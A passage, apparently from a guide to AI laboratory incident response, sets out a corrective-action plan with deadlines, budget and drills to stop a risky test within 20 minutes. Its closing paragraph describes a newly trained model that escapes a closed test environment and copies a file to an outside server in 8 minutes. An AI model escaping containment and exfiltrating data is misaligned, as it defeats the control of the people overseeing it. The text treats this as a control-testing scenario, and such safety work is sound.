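| Deadlines | 7 days for the authority, 30 for the contract, 45 for the command |
| Money | $600,000 a year, enough for one mistaken stop a month |
| Disclosure | The firm's other clients receive the finding within 30 days, without the laboratory's name. A public summary follows within 90 days. |
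| Measure of success | In six unannounced drills, four of them at night or on weekends, the test stops within 20 minutes of the alert. |
| Reopen if | The laboratory trains a new model, changes testing firm or reorganizes its on-call staff |

An engineer who knows that a false alarm will cost her department $50,000 will hesitate to act, even if she has written authority. If the department has a budget for mistakes, her manager has already accepted that cost.

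On day 45, both owners report that their actions are complete. The laboratory records them as "reported complete" and starts the drills. Five go well. In the sixth, the stop takes 70 minutes because the firm has replaced its login system and the command no longer works there, so the finding stays open. The two companies add an automatic nightly test of the command, at almost no cost, and schedule six more drills.

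All six drills succeed, though that could still be luck. The chief security officer sends the results to an outside assessor, who watches a seventh drill and checks the computer logs. The laboratory records a lesson learned only after this review.

Four months later, the laboratory trains a more capable model, which reopens the finding. The on-call staff again stop the test within 20 minutes, which meets their target. But when security staff run the new model in a closed copy of the test environment, it escapes and copies a file to a dummy outside server in 8 minutes, so the target is now too slow. The chief security officer writes a new corrective action, an automatic stop that doesn't wait for a person, and sets a date for testing it against the new model.
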